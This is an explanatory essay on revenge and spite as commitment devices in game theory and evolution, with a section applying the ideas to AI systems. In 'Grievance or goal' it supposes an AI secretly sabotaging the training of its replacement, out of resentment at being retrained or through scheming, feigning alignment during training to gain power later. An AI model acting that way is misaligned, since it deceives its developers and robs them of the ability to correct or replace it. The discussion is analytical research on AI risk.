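# Spite and Retaliation as Commitment Devices: Resentment, Strategy and the Motives of AI Systems

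## Credible threats, spite and resentment: the basic ideas

A commitment device is anything that binds an agent in advance to an act it would otherwise have no reason to carry out when the time comes. A general who burns the bridges behind his army has one, and so does a firm that signs a contract with a penalty clause. A desire for revenge can also be a commitment device. People tend to leave someone alone if they know she will retaliate whatever the consequences, so an emotion that looks wasteful may benefit her overall. Economists and evolutionary theorists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly to explain why people retaliate when they gain nothing by it. More recently, researchers have asked the same question about AI systems, which are also products of a selection process. That process is training, and it can have them compete or bargain with other agents.

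### A threat nobody believes

The problem that revenge might solve appears in a simple game with two players and two moves, usually called the trust game. Friedman and Singh (2009) build their theory of revenge on this game in *Equilibrium vengeance*. Player 1 moves first. She can opt out, which leaves both players with zero, or she can trust player 2, for instance by shipping him goods before he has paid. If she trusts him, he can cooperate, and each of them gains 1, or defect, and he gains 2 while she loses 1.

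| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opts out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 trusts, player 2 cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 trusts, player 2 defects | −1 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are material payoffs, meaning what an agent gains or loses in the resource that selection acts on (fitness in evolution, reward in training). Material payoffs are distinct from what the agent wants, but the distinction doesn't matter yet because both players want only their own material payoff.

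Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. If player 2 gets to choose, he defects, because defecting gives him 2 rather than 1. Player 1 can predict this, so she knows that trusting him would give her −1 and opting out would give her 0, and she opts out. Both players end up with 0, even though both understand the game and another possible outcome would have given each of them 1. A promise from player 2 wouldn't help, because defecting would still give him more once the goods had left the warehouse.

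Friedman and Singh add a third move: after a defection, player 1 can inflict a loss of any size on player 2, but she also loses something for each unit of harm. Suppose she loses half a unit. Player 2 gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so she has to take away more than 1 to make defection worse for him. A loss of 1.2 would leave him with 0.8 and reduce her own payoff by 0.6. If he expected her to inflict it, he would cooperate.

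Player 2 has no reason to expect punishment if player 1 cares only about material payoffs. Backward induction now starts from the new last move, where player 1 decides whether to punish. After the betrayal her payoff is −1, and punishing would lower it to −1.6, so she doesn't punish. The same holds for any punishment that reduces her own payoff, however slightly. Player 2 foresees this and defects. Player 1 foresees the defection and opts out, just as she would without the weapon.

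A credible threat is one that its target has reason to believe the threatener will carry out. Player 1's threat is not credible because, although she is able to punish, she has no reason to do so once the damage is done.

In long-running relationships, the reason to punish can be a future benefit. A supplier who expects to deal with the same customer every month may well punish a late payment, because doing so improves the customer's behaviour next month. Friedman and Singh accept that repetition can sustain cooperation in this way when two parties meet often, predictably and on equal terms. But they point out that people specialise in one-off opportunities with changing partners, where player 1 has no future gain to offset the 0.6.

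### Gaining by tying one's own hands

The general form of a remedy goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) stated it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Schelling recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea confirmed, before writing it up.

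In his simplest example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but saying he will pay no more is useless, because the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Because the buyer has made every price above $16,000 worse for himself, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and so accepts it.

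Threats pose the same problem more acutely. A shopkeeper who says she will match a competitor's price cut may only be reporting what she would do anyway. A threat is harder to make credible when the act would hurt both sides and the threatener would not want to carry it out when the time came, as with Player 1's threat in the trust game. Schelling observed that such a threatener does have an incentive to bind herself beforehand, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. She might stake her reputation on it, sign a contract with an outsider, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying the threat out. The committed party then leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop and the other sees this, the other has to yield.

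Commitment has drawbacks. A commitment that the other side cannot see is, in Schelling's phrase, "a needless surrender of flexibility". Two parties can also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, where an offer becomes irrevocable when signed but takes days to arrive. Both may sign offers with incompatible terms, leaving them with no deal.

His essay mentions revenge only briefly. A threatener, he wrote, can pretend to want revenge so badly that the damage to himself would not stop him, though this option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". Elsewhere he described a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. His state of mind, which shows in his face, binds him without a contract or money held by a third party.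 Similarly, a player 1 who would get more satisfaction from hurting a cheat than the 0.6 is worth to her has a reason to do it that the calculating player lacked.

### What counts as spite

In the literature on AI, this sort of wanting is called spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. The paper was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how AI might cause conflict and suffering on a large scale. Because the desire need only arise under some conditions, the definition is much wider than the everyday word. It covers a man who has been gentle for forty years but would ruin a business partner who cheated him, purely to see him ruined.

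Macé and colleagues distinguish three forms of spite. Generalized spite is aimed at anybody, as when a passer-by kicks over a stranger's sandcastle because the stranger wanted it to stand. Vengefulness is aimed only at people the agent believes have done wrong, as when a tenant pours concrete down the drains after what he considers an unfair eviction. Group-specific spite is aimed at members of a particular group, as when a football fan slashes the tyres of any car with the rival club's sticker on it. They describe an unconditional wish to impose large costs on others as rare in humans, and a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoers as ubiquitous. They also note that hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

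Vengefulness is the form that fits the trust game, because harm deters player 2 from defecting only if he can avoid it by cooperating. If player 1 would take 1.2 from him whatever player 2 did, player 2 would get 0.8 for defecting and −0.2 for cooperating, so he would defect.

Several other things look like spite and differ from it in ways that matter later.

Strategic punishment is harm done to a wrongdoer only for its effects, such as deterring further wrongs. A supermarket punishes strategically when it prosecutes every shoplifter, even over a chocolate bar, because word gets around. The manager need not bear the thief any ill will. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish punishment, where harm is a means to changing behaviour, from spite, where harm is the end and any benefits are secondary.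 The distinction has a practical use for Macé and colleagues, who want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour without wanting to hurt the offender as such.

An agent may also care about relative payoffs, meaning how its own gains compare with those of others. For example, the runner-up in a sales contest may hope that the leader's biggest client cancels. She would be just as pleased to win a client of that size herself, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted the leader to suffer. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, participants could give up one point to take three from an anonymous partner. A participant who cared only about the gap between them had reason to do so, because it improved their relative position by two points. Friedman and Singh's theory also distinguishes this motive from vengeance. A player can compare payoffs without knowing how the other player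 got his, whereas their avenger reacts to a betrayal and is otherwise indifferent to what the other player earns.

These distinctions are clear in theory but hard to observe in behaviour. Watson and colleagues illustrate theirs with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. When a partner had more food, capuchin monkeys were equally likely to remove its access however it had got the food. Watson and colleagues take the chimpanzees to be punishing and the capuchins to be spiteful. Both conclusions seem too quick. A chimpanzee that wants to hurt a thief and one that wants to prevent the next theft would remove the same food, and a capuchin that reacts to its partner's larger share may just mind having less. Telling such motives apart requires situations in which they lead to different acts.

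Sadism is pleasure in another's suffering, as in a guard who torments prisoners because he enjoys their cries. It often accompanies spite, but spite doesn't require anyone to suffer. An heir who burns an unpublished novel purely to defeat the wishes of its dead author is spiteful, even though the author feels nothing.

### Hamilton's spite

Biologists define spite by its effects on reproduction, so the actor needs no motive or even a mind. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, set out a scheme that goes back to the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton. It sorts social acts into four classes by how they affect the lifetime reproduction of the actor and the recipient. Mutualism benefits both. Selfishness benefits the actor and harms the recipient. Altruism benefits the recipient and spite harms the recipient, and in both cases the actor is harmed or at least gains nothing.

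It is hard to see how natural selection could favour an act that leaves both parties with fewer offspring, and Hamilton himself at first thought it could not. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain the exception through Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours a trait when

−C + RB > 0.

C is the reproductive cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient, and R the genetic relatedness between them. In a spiteful act, C is positive and B is negative, so the sum can exceed zero only if R is also negative. This happens when the victim is less genetically similar to the actor than the bystanders who benefit from the victim's loss are. The actor therefore has to pick its victims. Patel and colleagues show that harm that falls on others at random cannot be spite in this sense, because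 the victims are then on average as closely related to the actor as the bystanders are.

Red fire ants provide a real case. Workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it, and because the workers are sterile, they lose no offspring by killing. Foster and colleagues illustrate the logic with a simplified model in which relatedness between killer and victim is −p/(1−p), where p is the share of the population that carries the variant. Relatedness falls from −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the variant to −4 when four fifths do, so selection for the killing grows stronger as the variant spreads.

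Such cases are scarce because most animals that harm others gain something, if only less competition. A male bower bird that wrecks a rival's bower reduces the rival's success with females, and Hamilton counted the act as selfish for that reason. Foster and colleagues apply the same rule to delayed benefits. If a vengeful temperament brings a net benefit over a lifetime by keeping cheats away, it therefore counts as selfish under Hamilton's definition, even though the avenger wants only to see the offender hurt. Watson and colleagues avoid this confusion by distinguishing "evolutionary" from "psychological" spite, and the theory of commitment concerns the psychological kind.

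### Resentment

A vengeful agent can go for years without wanting to hurt anyone. A perceived wrong triggers resentment, the emotional state in which the agent wants to retaliate. Friedman and Singh simplify this by assuming that players become vengeful towards those who betray their trust and are otherwise ordinarily selfish.

The rule leaves open what counts as a wrong. The best-known answer comes from a lecture about free will. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, asks his audience to imagine someone treading on their hand. It may hurt just as much if the person was trying to help as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but only in the second case do we feel a particular kind and degree of resentment. Strawson concludes that resentment is a reaction to the quality of another's will towards us, to ill will or indifference, and that the injury matters largely as evidence of it.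 (His resentment need not lead to a wish for revenge. The theory of commitment needs the kind that does.)

Excuses support Strawson's view that resentment responds to the will behind an act. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" remove the resentment without changing the injury, because they show that the will behind the act was not hostile. Other pleas, such as that he is only a child or is seriously deranged, give us reason to stop treating the person as someone to resent at all. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing the person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson writes of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

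A strategic punisher can hold the objective attitude throughout. The supermarket manager only needs to know what shoplifters respond to. Someone who resents a wrong has a different aim. In Strawson's lecture, a pessimist about free will objects that the usefulness of blame and punishment in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as we understand them.

Yet people tend to feel resentment in roughly the cases where deterrence can work. Strawson's other disputant, the optimist, notes that punishment generally regulates behaviour only in the absence of factors like ignorance, accident, compulsion and insanity. Much the same factors make resentment fade. So people may tend to resent injuries that a threat could have prevented, and let go of those it could not have, without thinking about deterrence. We would expect roughly this pattern if natural selection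 had kept resentment for its deterrent effect, but also if people simply care about the attitudes of others, so the match is only suggestive.

### Grievance or goal

Suppose an AI system turns against the company that built it, for example by secretly sabotaging the training of its replacement. It might resent its developers, perhaps because they retrained it over its objections or broke a promise to it. Or it might have no feelings about them and do it because a replacement would get in the way of something it wants.

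Most of the worry about AI systems that deceive their developers concerns the second possibility, usually called scheming. A scheming system pretends to be aligned (to have the aims its developers intended) during training or testing so that it can gain power or pursue other goals later. Macé and colleagues describe the reasoning behind scheming without using the word. In one of their scenarios, a system acquires a goal during training, comes to understand how training works, and concludes that it can best serve the goal by scoring well for now, so that it eventually gets out into the real world. As far as the scenario goes, nobody has wronged this system. Its stance towards its developers is close to Strawson's objective attitude, since it treats them as people to manage.

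Now consider a system that fits neither story. Suppose training puts it through many encounters with other agents, and versions of it that retaliate score better because the other agents learn to expect retaliation and give way. CLR's researchers list this among the routes by which training might produce spite. Suppose also that the disposition carries over to humans, and that the system one day sabotages the work of developers whom it takes to have wronged it. It acts out of grievance, because it wants them to suffer for what they did. It expects no advantage from the sabotage, and there may be none to expect. But it has this disposition because retaliation was useful in training, where it deterred other agents.

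Both answers can be true, since one gives the system's reason and the other explains how it came to have such reasons. That history does not turn the reason into a hidden calculation. The system need never have wanted deterrence, just as a hungry man need not want to maintain his blood sugar. But calling the sabotage a mere outburst would miss that the system acquired the disposition because of its effects, and that those effects depend on the system not considering whether retaliating is worthwhile. Player 1's threat failed in the trust game because she did consider whether carrying it out was worthwhile.

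Agents can also cultivate a grievance on purpose, which further blurs the division between resentment and strategy. Schelling's example is the union official who stirs up the members before a wage negotiation so that he could not accept a low offer even if he wanted to. The members' anger is real, and the official uses it strategically. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using such a tactic by conscious logic, by intuition or by accident. It is harder still to separate anger from strategy in a single agent that has learned to nurse its grudges because they work, since an observer cannot question the angry party and the strategist separately, as they could with the union.

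Resentment that works as a deterrent is also hard to combine with scheming. A schemer's plan depends on its developers not knowing what it wants, but a threat deters only those who know about it. A system that hides its resentment from its developers therefore doesn't deter them, but it still suffers the losses that come with any revenge it takes.

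## How a desire for revenge makes a threat believable

Schelling's buyer needed a third party to hold his bet. In the late 1980s two economists argued that emotions can make a commitment believable without a third party. Jack Hirshleifer made the argument in a 1987 chapter, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank made it in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Friedman and Singh say both works inspired their own model of revenge.

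### Guilt, anger and the kidnapper

Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, sums up Frank's argument using guilt and anger. Guilt makes people keep a promise when dispassionate calculation favours cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat, however much they lose by doing so, when calculation favours letting the matter go.

Promises raise the same difficulty as threats, and Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates it with a story from Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, provided she doesn't give evidence against him. She gladly promises not to, but he knows she will have no reason to keep her promise once she is free. He could let her go if he could tell that she would feel terrible about breaking her word. Player 1 in the trust game is in the victim's position, except that she needs player 2 to believe a threat.

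A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books points out the apparent paradox that calculating, selfish creatures are supposed to do worse for themselves than impulsive, emotional ones. The paradox goes away because a person can gain from being known as someone who would take revenge, even though each act of revenge is a loss.

But anger makes a threat believable only if it meets three conditions. Like any commitment, it has to be visible to the other side beforehand. It has to be real, because a player who is only pretending won't retaliate once the goods are gone. It also has to be hard to fake, because if calm people could easily look vengeful, they all would, and player 2 would learn nothing from the look.

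Collins, in *Emotions*, quotes Richard Nixon describing his "Madman Theory", a plan to pretend to the North Vietnamese that he was beyond restraint. Nixon was plainly still calculating, since he could explain the plan to an aide, and the plan depended on the North Vietnamese not finding that out. Friedman and Singh cite the economist Larry Samuelson's point that evolution favours those who can appear more committed than they are, and they conclude that perfect knowledge of other people's tempers is unrealistic. Still, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, mention an experiment in which people could to some degree tell from facial cues who would turn destructive.

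*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) defines affections as stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people, and passions as responses to friendly or unfriendly acts, such as anger at a cheat. Hirshleifer allows that either can lead a self-interested party to cooperate, within limits, and uses King Lear as a case where goodwill fails. Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters, who turn on him once they have it. The play also shows a limit on anger. When Lear swears revenge on both daughters, his anger is plainly real, but he has no means of punishing them because he has already given away his kingdom and they are stripping him of his knights.

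Game theorists have a more basic objection to Frank's argument. Calling player 1 angry doesn't change the payoffs, so if she is rational she still won't punish. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a 2004 critique, reads Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization, which is roughly that a rational agent can stick to a cooperative policy even when breaking it would give a higher payoff. The critique calls the case against that idea devastating.

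This objection has less force against revenge than it first appears, because anger can change what player 1 wants rather than hold her to a course she would rather abandon. Backward induction then works as usual with her new preferences. Strong emotion may also make people worse at calculating. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, measured arousal through the skin while people bargained, and report that arousal interfered with their ability to reason back from later moves. But an avenger can make a credible threat and still calculate perfectly well, as Friedman and Singh's does.

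### Revenge in the trust game

In Friedman and Singh's model, a betrayed player 1 chooses how much harm h to inflict on player 2, at a cost to her of c per unit. The new element is a number v for her vengefulness. After a betrayal her utility, meaning the quantity she tries to make as large as possible, is

U = y + v ln h,

where y is her material payoff and ln is the natural logarithm. If player 2 cooperates, her utility is simply y.

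The logarithm makes each further unit of harm less satisfying than the one before. Each unit costs her the same, so at some point she stops. Her material payoff after punishing is −1 − ch, which means that she chooses h to maximise

−1 − ch + v ln h.

A little more harm costs her c per unit and brings her v/h per unit in satisfaction. She stops where the two are equal:

h = v/c.

Punishing a defector lowers her material payoff by ch, which equals v, so v is the amount she will give up for revenge. The defector is left with 2 − v/c. Cooperating gives him 1, so he cooperates if 2 − v/c is less than 1, which is true whenever v is greater than c.

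Let each unit of harm cost her half a unit, as before, so c = 0.5.

| Vengefulness v | Harm to a defector | Defector's payoff | Player 1's payoff after a betrayal | Player 2's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Defect |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | Cooperate |

At v = 2, she would take 4 from a defector and leave him with −2. He therefore cooperates, she can safely trust him, and each of them gets 1. At v = 0.25, she would take only 0.5, so he defects, because he would still get 1.5 instead of the 1 from cooperating. If she foresees this, she opts out, as a player with no vengefulness would. If she trusts him by mistake, she ends up at −1.25, whereas that player would end up at −1, so a little vengefulness is worse than none. At v = 0.6, the punishment takes 1.2 from him and 0.6 from her. Player 1 could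 not credibly threaten this while she cared only about material payoffs, but her vengefulness now makes the threat credible.

How strong a desire for revenge she needs depends on c, the amount she gives up for each unit of harm she inflicts. If c were 0.1, the mild avenger with v = 0.25 would inflict 2.5 units of harm while giving up the same 0.25, and player 2 would cooperate. In these terms, Lear's problem was that his c had become enormous.

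The satisfaction of revenge is not a material payoff, and Friedman and Singh add it to the avenger's utility but not to her fitness. Hirshleifer likewise held that an emotion can survive in competition with self-interested players only if it brings material gains. Utility and material payoff can differ widely. With v = 3, player 1 would inflict 6 units of harm on a defector and finish with a material payoff of −4, but her utility would be about 1.4, which is more than the 1 she gets from an honest partner. She would therefore prefer to meet a defector, even though selection would act only on the −4. This odd preference comes from the logarithm, which Friedman and Singh chose for convenience. Their results require only that harm and cost both rise with v over a wide enough range.

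She therefore gains only when the threat of revenge works and she doesn't have to carry it out. If player 2 knows how vengeful she is and neither of them makes errors, he cooperates, she never loses the 2 units by taking revenge, and she gets 1 where a calm player would have opted out for 0. Friedman and Singh then add errors to the model. Someone who means to opt out may twist an ankle and have to depend on the other party, or someone who means to cooperate may oversleep or get stuck in traffic. In such cases the vengeful player takes revenge and bears the loss, so the frequency of these errors helps determine whether vengeful types can survive selection.

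### Anger that depends on expectations

In this model a betrayal always makes player 1 equally angry. Anger doesn't seem to work quite like that. A commuter who has given up on the trains shrugs at a delay that would infuriate a tourist, and Battigalli and colleagues build their theory on this sort of difference. They define frustration as the gap between the payoff a person expected at the outset and the best payoff he can still get. If he can still get what he expected, or more, his frustration is zero. A frustrated person in a two-player game then maximises

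own payoff − θ × frustration × the other's payoff,

where θ (theta) measures how prone he is to anger. The more frustrated he is, the more he will give up to bring the other person down.

In the paper's main example, Ann makes Bob an offer. A fair offer gives them 2 each. A greedy offer gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 if he accepts, and nothing to either if he refuses. If Bob expected the fair offer and gets the greedy one, the most he can now get is 1, so his frustration is 2 − 1 = 1. Accepting is worth 1 − 3θ to him, where θ measures his temper, and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses if θ is above 1/3. If he had expected the greedy offer all along, he wouldn't be frustrated, and with the same temper he would take the 1.

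So the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In an equilibrium, both players predict each other correctly and neither wants to act differently. In one, Bob expects Ann to be fair and would refuse anything less, so she is fair. In the other, he expects her to be greedy and puts up with it, so she is greedy. Bob never gets angry in either equilibrium, for the same reason that Friedman and Singh's avenger never has to take revenge. Battigalli and colleagues also prove that, in two-player games where one player moves and the other responds, an anger-prone responder always does at least as well materially in equilibrium as a calm one.

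If anger depends on expectations, words can affect anger by changing expectations. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith develop this idea in *Credible Threats* (2025) with a simple game. Ann can share, which leaves her $7 and Bob $13, or grab, which leaves her $17 and Bob $3. If she grabs, Bob can accept his $3 or destroy all $20. He can send her a message before she chooses. Standard game theory treats the message as irrelevant because it doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

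Suppose Bob has θ = 0.03 and at first thinks Ann is as likely to grab as to share. He plans to accept if she grabs, so he expects $8, halfway between $13 and $3. If she does grab, the best he can get is $3, and his frustration is 5. Accepting is then worth 3 − 0.03 × 5 × 17, or 0.45, to him. Destroying everything is worth 0, so he accepts, and a threat to destroy everything would be empty.

Now he tells Ann that he will destroy the money if she grabs, and he thinks she believes him. He puts the chance that she will share at 90%, which raises the amount he expects to $11.70. If she grabs anyway, his frustration is 8.7, and accepting is worth 3 − 0.03 × 8.7 × 17, or about −1.44, so he would now rather destroy the money. The payoffs and his temper have not changed; he made the threat credible by announcing it and expecting it to work.

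A threat can also fail because Ann doesn't believe it. Bob's anger depends on whether he thinks she believed him. If he knows that she ignores threats, he still expects little, so he isn't angry enough to retaliate when she grabs, and he takes his $3, as she assumed he would. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that there is also an equilibrium in which Bob threatens and Ann shares, although she would have grabbed if he had said nothing, and they report laboratory evidence consistent with the theory.

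Bob may send the message calmly, as a negotiating move. In that case he plays the part of both the union official and the angry members in Schelling's example, whereas Friedman and Singh's avenger does not choose her temper.

### Bystanders, excess and feuds

Anger deters people only if it is directed at those who provoke it. Battigalli and colleagues compare several versions of anger. In the crudest, simple anger, a frustrated person turns on whoever is within reach. For example, Andy the handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice, who did nothing. Anger like this can ruin a threat. Suppose Bob could accept Ann's greedy offer and seriously harm a bystander, Darryl. With simple anger, he would choose that over refusing, because it satisfies his anger and he keeps his 1. Ann could then make the greedy offer without being punished. If Bob turns only on people whose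 actions caused his frustration, he has no reason to hurt Darryl, and his threat to refuse Ann's offer remains believable.

Anger that depends on intentions, as Strawson's resentment does, has a different problem. Suppose Bob is sure that Ann means to be fair. If she makes a greedy offer, he assumes it was a mistake, doesn't blame her, and accepts. But then Ann would do better to make greedy offers, so no equilibrium exists in which his anger keeps her fair every time. With θ = 1, in one equilibrium she is greedy a quarter of the time and he refuses a third of her greedy offers. This result depends on the assumption that players never revise their beliefs about each other's intentions, an assumption Battigalli and colleagues themselves find questionable. If Bob treated a greedy offer as evidence about Ann, he would be harder to exploit.

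Nothing in these models keeps the harm in proportion to the wrong, either. With c = 0.5, any loss greater than 1 is enough to deter player 2 from defecting, yet an avenger with v = 2 inflicts a loss of 4. This makes no difference as long as he cooperates. But suppose he meant to cooperate and failed to because he overslept. Friedman and Singh's avenger reacts to the defection, not to the reason for it, so she still inflicts the full loss, leaving him at −2 and herself at −3. Someone who cared only about deterrence would have wanted a punishment just large enough to work, but she couldn't have made anyone believe she would carry it out.

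Player 2 may well think that losing 4 units for oversleeping is an outrage. In the model he can't act on this because player 1 has the last move, but outside it he can retaliate. If he has the same temper and retaliating has the same effects, he makes her lose 4 units and loses 2 himself, which leaves her at −7 and him at −4. She now has a new wrong to avenge, and if she retaliates again, she falls to −9 and he falls to −8. Both can continue while sincerely believing that the other started it. Deterrence doesn't stop them, because a threat to punish wrongdoing has little effect on someone who believes he is punishing a wrong himself.

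A reputation for revenge also helps people who are in the wrong. A thief known to retaliate against anyone who reports him deters his victims in the same way that player 1 deters cheats.

Mutual anger can do damage even when it doesn't lead to a feud. *Anger in social conflict* describes an experiment by Allred and colleagues in which negotiators who felt high anger and low compassion for each other achieved lower joint gains.

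A threat can provoke the act it was meant to prevent. If Ann had been counting on the $17, Bob's threat leaves her with $7 at best, so by the same formula her frustration is 10. If her θ is above about 0.054, she would rather grab and see them both get nothing than hand him $13. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that this can't happen in an equilibrium where neither player randomises. Bob would foresee her grab and expect nothing, so it wouldn't frustrate him, and he would take his $3. But their proof assumes that Ann and Bob predict each other correctly. If Bob makes the threat expecting her to back down, and she is too insulted to do so, he will be furious too and will destroy the money.

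## When selection keeps vengeful preferences and when it removes them

In the trust game, player 1's vengeful temper was an assumption of the model. Whether such a temper could arise and last is a separate question, since an avenger loses something every time she takes revenge. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) identifies three obstacles. The losses from taking revenge may outweigh the protection it brings. A small amount of vengefulness brings losses but deters nobody, so the trait may never get started. And people who only look vengeful can enjoy the protection without ever taking revenge.

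### Selection on what agents want

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In a direct evolutionary model, an agent inherits a move, and moves that earn more become more common. In the indirect approach, an agent inherits a preference and does whatever best satisfies it, given what it expects from others, but selection depends only on material payoffs. A preference that sometimes leads to wasteful acts can therefore spread if it improves others' behavior enough to outweigh the waste.

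Suppose Ann proposes how to split €4, and Bob can accept or leave them both with nothing. If Ann can see the smallest offer Bob is too angry to go below, she offers him that amount, whether it is €2 or €3. Selection among responders then favours ever greater demands, regardless of fairness. If Ann can't see Bob's temper, she makes the same offer to every responder, and selection favours calm responders because angry ones only turn down money that calm ones would have taken.

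Güth and Kliemt applied the approach to the trust game in 1994, and much of Güth's work with co-authors is about kindness in player 2. If player 2 values each unit of player 1's payoff at more than half a unit of his own, he cooperates without any threat. Friedman and Singh point out that such kindness isn't stable by itself, because slightly less friendly people take more of the chances to profit at others' expense and displace the friendlier ones. Vengeful people can remove that advantage by punishing the unfriendly. But Friedman and Singh then ask "who guards the guardians?", because punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff.

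### What revenge costs the avenger

Friedman and Singh (2009) work through an example in which player 1 loses half a unit of payoff for each unit of harm she inflicts, as before (c = 0.5), and is either calm (v = 0) or vengeful (v = 2). Each player does the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time, and player 2 misreads player 1's temper 10% of the time.

Suppose a tenth of the people in player 1's role are vengeful. Player 2 cooperates with those who look vengeful and cheats the rest, so the vengeful trust him and the calm opt out. When a vengeful player trusts, player 2 cooperates 86% of the time and she gains 1. The other 14% of the time he misreads her or slips, and she loses 3, 1 from the betrayal and 2 from her revenge. She averages 0.44 when she trusts, and 0.418 overall because she opts out by accident 5% of the time. A calm player earns nothing except when she trusts by accident,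 and then player 2 usually cheats her. She averages −0.036, so the vengeful should become more common.

When more than 75% of players are vengeful, player 2 does better to cooperate with everybody, because too many of those who look calm are avengers he has misread. At exactly 75%, a quarter of the calm-looking players are vengeful, so cheating one of them gains him 1 and brings an expected loss of a quarter of 4, which is also 1. Above 75%, calm players can trust him too, and they earn 0.855 while the vengeful earn 0.760. The vengeful lose the difference by avenging accidents, so vengeful players should become less common.

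| Share who are vengeful | What happens | Vengeful earn | Calm earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | All opt out; player 2 cheats anyone who trusts him | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only the vengeful trust; player 2 goes by looks | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| 13.6% to 75% | The vengeful and some of the calm trust; some in player 2's role go by looks and others always cooperate | 0.570 | 0 |
| Above 75% | All trust; player 2 cooperates with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

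The top two rows overlap between 0.2% and 3.6%, where either pattern can hold, depending on what people expect of each other. (The paper prints this overlap as 3.6% to 13.6%, which contradicts its own inequalities. It also prints two other values for the 0.570, neither of which its formula yields.)

### Two long-run outcomes

In every row, one type earns more than the other, so their shares keep changing. Friedman and Singh therefore look for states in which all surviving types earn the same and no newcomer would earn more, and they find two.

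In one of them, vengeful and calm players live side by side. If we hold the vengeful type at v = 2, this happens when 75% of those in player 1's role are vengeful and about 8% of those in player 2's role cheat only people who look calm, while the rest cooperate with everyone. By Friedman and Singh's formulas, vengeful and calm players then both earn about 0.733. If more people cheated those who look calm, calm players would do worse and vengeful players would spread. But with more vengeful players, this kind of cheating would stop being worthwhile and fewer people would do it. Calm players therefore benefit from a reputation that vengeful players maintain at a loss to themselves.

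Friedman and Singh also let the strength of the temper evolve. They assume that player 2 misreads an avenger with probability

a = 0.5 exp(−kv²),

where k measures how well people read tempers. When v is close to zero, he might as well toss a coin. With k = 0.5, he misreads an avenger with v = 1 about 30% of the time and one with v = 2 about 7% of the time. A fiercer temper is easier to recognise but costs more whenever something goes wrong, and selection settles on the value that balances the two. For k = 0.5 the mix can exist as long as people slip less than about 23% of the time. For k = 0.1, where they read tempers much less well, the limit is about 13%. The vengeful are less fierce when others read tempers better, and there are more of them when revenge is more expensive.

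In the other outcome, there is no vengeance. Player 2 cheats anyone who trusts him, so player 1 opts out, and the few avengers who appear do worse than calm players. This outcome exists whatever the error rate and however well people can tell who is vengeful.

The outcome depends on where a population starts. In an earlier draft of the small-groups paper, Friedman and Singh (2003) describe a version of the model in which both players choose at the same time and everyone is equally vengeful. With the same c and v as above, cooperation takes over if more than half the population already cooperates and dies out if less than half does. The good outcome of the main model may also be less secure, because Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population would return to that mix after a disturbance. In their simulations, though, populations that started near the mix seemed to average out to it.

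### How vengefulness could get started

If everybody begins calm, a new avenger can do well only if she is fierce enough to deter cheating. Friedman and Singh expect temperament to change in small steps, as height does, so fierce avengers would have to descend from mild ones, who do worse than calm players. In a population where everyone opts out, a player with v = 0.25 still trusts by accident 5% of the time. Player 2 nearly always cheats her, and each time she takes revenge that lowers her own payoff by 0.25 but is too weak to have deterred him. This leaves her about 0.012 below a calm player. The loss is small, but it recurs in every generation and grows as v rises towards the point where revenge would begin to deter. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem, and they know of no solution to it in a large population of strangers.

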